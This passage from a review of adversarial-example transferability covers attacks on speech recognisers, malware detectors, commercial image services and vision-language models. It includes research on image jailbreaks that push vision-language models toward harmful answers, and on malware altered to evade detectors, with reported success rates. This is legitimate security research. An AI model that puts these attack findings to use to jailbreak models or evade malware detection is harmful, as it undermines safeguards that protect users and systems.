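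This helps explain why no adversarial examples transferred between full-size recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues first tested DeepSpeech, a widely studied recogniser, and got a transfer rate of 0% whatever they changed. They also trained several large recognisers without recurrent layers, all in the same way, on 1,000 hours of speech, and nothing transferred between those either.

The role of the MFCCs is less clear. Without them, transfer fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, possibly because the longer attack overfitted the surrogate, whereas the number of steps made no difference when the MFCCs were included. The researchers conclude that MFCCs protect the model by smoothing the decision boundary. In the image experiments, however, smoother surrogates usually gave better transfer. Removing the MFCCs changed both the surrogate and the victim, so the experiment can't separate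 the effects of the two changes.

Targeted attacks can transfer even when transcripts are long. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) and a later version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, report that such attacks transfer between large recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from audio without transcripts. This pretraining may give the recognisers more features in common.

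Earlier failures may also be partly due to the attack method. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the examples computed on DeepSpeech were too specific to that model, and that making the perturbation robust may matter more than how similar the models are. It cites an earlier attack that allowed for random noise and transferred from an open recogniser to a commercial one made by iFlytek.

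### Malware that has to keep working

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but the bytes of a program can't be changed by tiny amounts, and many changes stop the program from running. Malware detectors also often work from a list of features instead of the program itself. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting "inverse mapping problem", in which a change to the feature list may not correspond to any change an attacker could make to a working program. Attackers therefore mostly add content, as in the earlier attacks on PDF detectors.

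*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) provides the best-matched comparison. With ten bytes changed, a white-box attack evaded the detector 90% of the time. An attack computed on a single substitute model, which differed from the detector because of randomness in training, succeeded 35% of the time, or about 0.39 times the white-box rate. Training more substitutes and fooling them all at once brought the attack close to white-box effectiveness, so most of the loss came from features specific to one training run.

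With a budget of ten bytes, a few poor choices can greatly weaken an attack. Suppose that each of the ten best changes lowers the victim's score by 1. If the surrogate identifies only four of them, and its other six choices lower the score by 0.1 each, the score falls by 4.6 instead of 10. The DREBIN attacks that added only five features faced the same problem. On an image, the attacker spreads the budget over thousands of pixels, so a few poor choices matter much less.

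Other studies found even less transfer. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), at most 2 of 400 single-step examples transferred in each set of experiments. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) reports that programs altered to fool MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, were poor at evading other detectors.

The choice of attack also strongly affects transfer. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) compared two attacks that used the same surrogate (a set of decision trees) against the same victim (MalConv). One evaded the surrogate 76% of the time and the victim 60% of the time. The other evaded the surrogate 54% of the time and the victim only 11%. These figures compare two different detectors, so they are not black-to-white ratios, but they show that an attack can transfer poorly even when the two models share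 weaknesses.

Transfer can be high when the attacker may change more of the input. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning-based Malware Detection*, trained surrogates and victims on the same Android apps with the same features, and allowed the attack only to add features. The victim in the table is a neural network, and the budget is the share of modifiable features the attack could use.

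| Surrogate | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with one layer fewer | 27% | 68% | 93% | 94% |
| Logistic regression | 5% | 46% | 84% | 96% |
| SVM | 4% | 27% | 73% | 91% |

The similar network was a much better surrogate at the smallest budget, but its advantage disappeared at 4%. These are again fooling rates, since the count includes only apps that had already fooled the surrogate.

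Attacks in the other direction did far worse. With a budget of 6%, attacks built on combinations of the three other model types fooled an SVM, a logistic regression and a ridge classifier only 12% to 24% of the time. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of surrogates that include a neural network. The linear victims may also have larger margins, and without their white-box rates we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

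Combining surrogates did not reliably help either. Three linear models together fooled the neural network 96% of the time at a budget of 5%, but adding a network with the victim's structure reduced this to 55%. Combining substitutes for the production detector had the opposite effect, so the benefit of averaging depends on which models the attacker combines and how.

In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on a random forest's answers and used it to attack the forest. The forest misclassified 11.8% of files without an attack, up to 52.9% under FGSM and up to 45.2% under PGD. The paper also divides the forest's error by the surrogate's and reports ratios from 0.24 to 0.80. These ratios imply that the surrogate's error was about 66% for both attacks at every budget, but the text describes it as rising with the budget, so the ratios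 are unreliable. The attacks also changed the features directly, and the altered features might not correspond to working programs.

A strategy for altering malware can transfer better than the altered files do. McFadden and colleagues trained an agent to choose changes on a surrogate, then let it continue against the victim. This raised the success rate by 82%, in relative terms, compared with taking files that had evaded the surrogate and sending them to the victim. But the agent also saw the victim's responses to its queries, so part of the improvement comes from feedback.

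### Commercial image services

Researchers usually know their victim models' training data, but a real attacker may not. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested transfer attacks on image services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They trained small surrogates on about 500 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, then combined different surrogates and attacks into 180 settings, each of which produced 200 altered images.

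Successes were difficult to count because a service returns several labels with confidence scores, and may correctly describe a baseball as "sports". The researchers therefore matched the labels by hand and ignored those with low confidence. They counted an untargeted success if no acceptable label for the original object remained, and a targeted success if the surrogate's wrong label appeared. The table gives averages over the attacks from ResNet surrogates.

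| Service | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Targeted success can exceed untargeted success because a service may return both the correct label and the attacker's target label. Mao and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the services, partly because they chose the classes and matched the labels themselves. The untargeted rates may also include images that a service would have misclassified without the attack.

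Several laboratory findings did not hold against these services. Pretrained surrogates were about five percentage points more accurate, but they lowered untargeted success by about two points and raised targeted success by about two. VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper versions of the same design by about eight points, so simpler surrogates were not always better. No design stood out, although an earlier study had found that VGG networks made much better surrogates than other designs. Making the surrogate more confident in its wrong answer did not reliably help when confidence was measured by the gap between its raw scores. The gap between its probabilities predicted success better.

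The finding that single-step attacks transfer better than many-step ones did hold. FGSM's untargeted success rate was about seven percentage points higher than PGD's and twelve points higher than that of CW, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation.

Mao and colleagues conclude that "model similarity" is not a well-defined concept, because pretraining the surrogate moved the two kinds of success in opposite directions. This result rules out a single scale of similarity based on accuracy, but similarity could still be defined by gradient alignment, which nobody outside these companies can measure. The choice of service accounted for about 65% of the variation in untargeted success and the attack algorithm for another 24%, while the surrogate's pretraining and changes to its training data accounted for only about 1%.

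Some of the success probably came from damage to the images. As a test, the researchers added random noise that changed every pixel value by 0.1, about 26/255, and kept drawing new noise until the image fooled the surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts. The resulting images fooled Google 39.1% of the time, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%. All four rates are higher than the averages in the table, although those averages include attacks with much smaller perturbations.

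The researchers see the noise test as evidence that a perturbation's ℓ₂ length drives transfer. But noise generated without gradients has no obvious way to exploit weaknesses shared by two models, except through the selection on the surrogate.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text. Most combine an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, with a language model and a connector between the two. Developers often reuse public encoders and language models, so two vision-language models can share whole components.

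Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether shared components lead to transfer. Using more than 40 open models, they optimised images to make a model give harmful answers to a wide range of requests. The white-box attacks always succeeded, but the images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but did not transfer to models outside the group.

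Partial transfer appeared only between nearly identical models. The researchers scored how harmful and useful the answers were, on a scale up to 100%.

| Relationship between surrogate and victim | Result on the victim |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, victim trained on additional data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the surrogate |
| Same model, trained for three passes through the data instead of one | About 40%, compared with about 30% for an unoptimised image |
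| Same starting weights, but the victim's connector trained first on its own | No transfer |

Attacking eight models closely related to the victim together brought the score near its maximum, except when the victim's connector had first been trained on its own. That failure shows that shared components do not guarantee shared weaknesses, since the victim and the other models had the same encoder, language model and starting weights.

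Attacks that change what a model perceives in an image transfer much better than attacks that change how it responds to a request. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph, within a max-norm budget of 16/255, so that public image encoders represented it like a different target photograph. They asked closed models to describe the altered image. An attack succeeded if another model judged the description similar enough to a description of the target, which roughly meant that both had the same main subject.

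Across 1,000 pairs of photographs, the attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on average against six commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2026 the researchers tested five newer models, and the average was 66.7%. Success rates ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Outsiders cannot run the white-box attack on the closed models for comparison because they lack the weights. But white-box success cannot exceed 100%, so the average surrogate success on the first six models implies a ratio of surrogate to white-box success of at least 0.75. Lenient scoring is unlikely to explain the result, because an older attack with the same surrogates and budget succeeded only 0.1% of the time. Other older attacks reached up to 58.9% under the same conditions, so the attack method can matter as much as the choice of surrogate.

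Jia and colleagues targeted a representation that many encoders probably share, since any good encoder has to represent a dog differently from a car. Their approach resembles the attacks on internal features that transferred between image classifiers with different labels. Schaeffer and colleagues' images instead had to change how a language model responded to a request, which depends on how the connector and the language model use the encoder's output. Training can change that use a great deal without affecting how well the model describes pictures.

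### What separates high ratios from low ones

The type of output affects transfer mainly through how much of the output the attacker has to get right. Speaker recognisers process audio much as speech recognisers do, but they identify a person rather than transcribe words. Abdullah and colleagues note that targeted attacks do transfer between speaker recognisers. The closed vision-language models produce whole sentences, but the attack only had to get the main subject right, which is closer to choosing one class than to producing an exact transcript.

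Preprocessing puts a surrogate attacker at a disadvantage to a white-box attacker, who can include it when computing gradients. In a smaller test with 100 pairs of photographs, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 85.5% of the time against the six commercial models. Cleaning the images beforehand lowered this to 68.8% on average across six methods. JPEG compression reduced success by only 5 points, while a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, reduced it by 25. Cleaning would probably lower white-box success too, so the ratio of black-box to white-box success may have fallen less than black-box success itself.

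Training randomness weakens some attacks less than it weakened the ten-byte malware attack. *NetGuise* (2026) learns to alter network traffic so that classifiers misidentify it early in a connection. Its success on classifiers that shared the surrogate's architecture but were trained independently was only 5.8% to 14.4% below the white-box level. When the architectures differed, success depended on the choice of surrogate. On one dataset, the attack fooled the same victim 84.2% of the time when built on a larger surrogate and 72.6% when built on a smaller one.

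Shared components help attacks transfer if the victim still uses them as the surrogate does. Pretraining may explain why attacks transfer between some large speech recognisers, and it clearly improved transfer between the deepfake detectors discussed earlier. But in the vision-language experiments, sharing an encoder was not enough for attacks to transfer, and an adversarial image became less effective against the same model as training continued.
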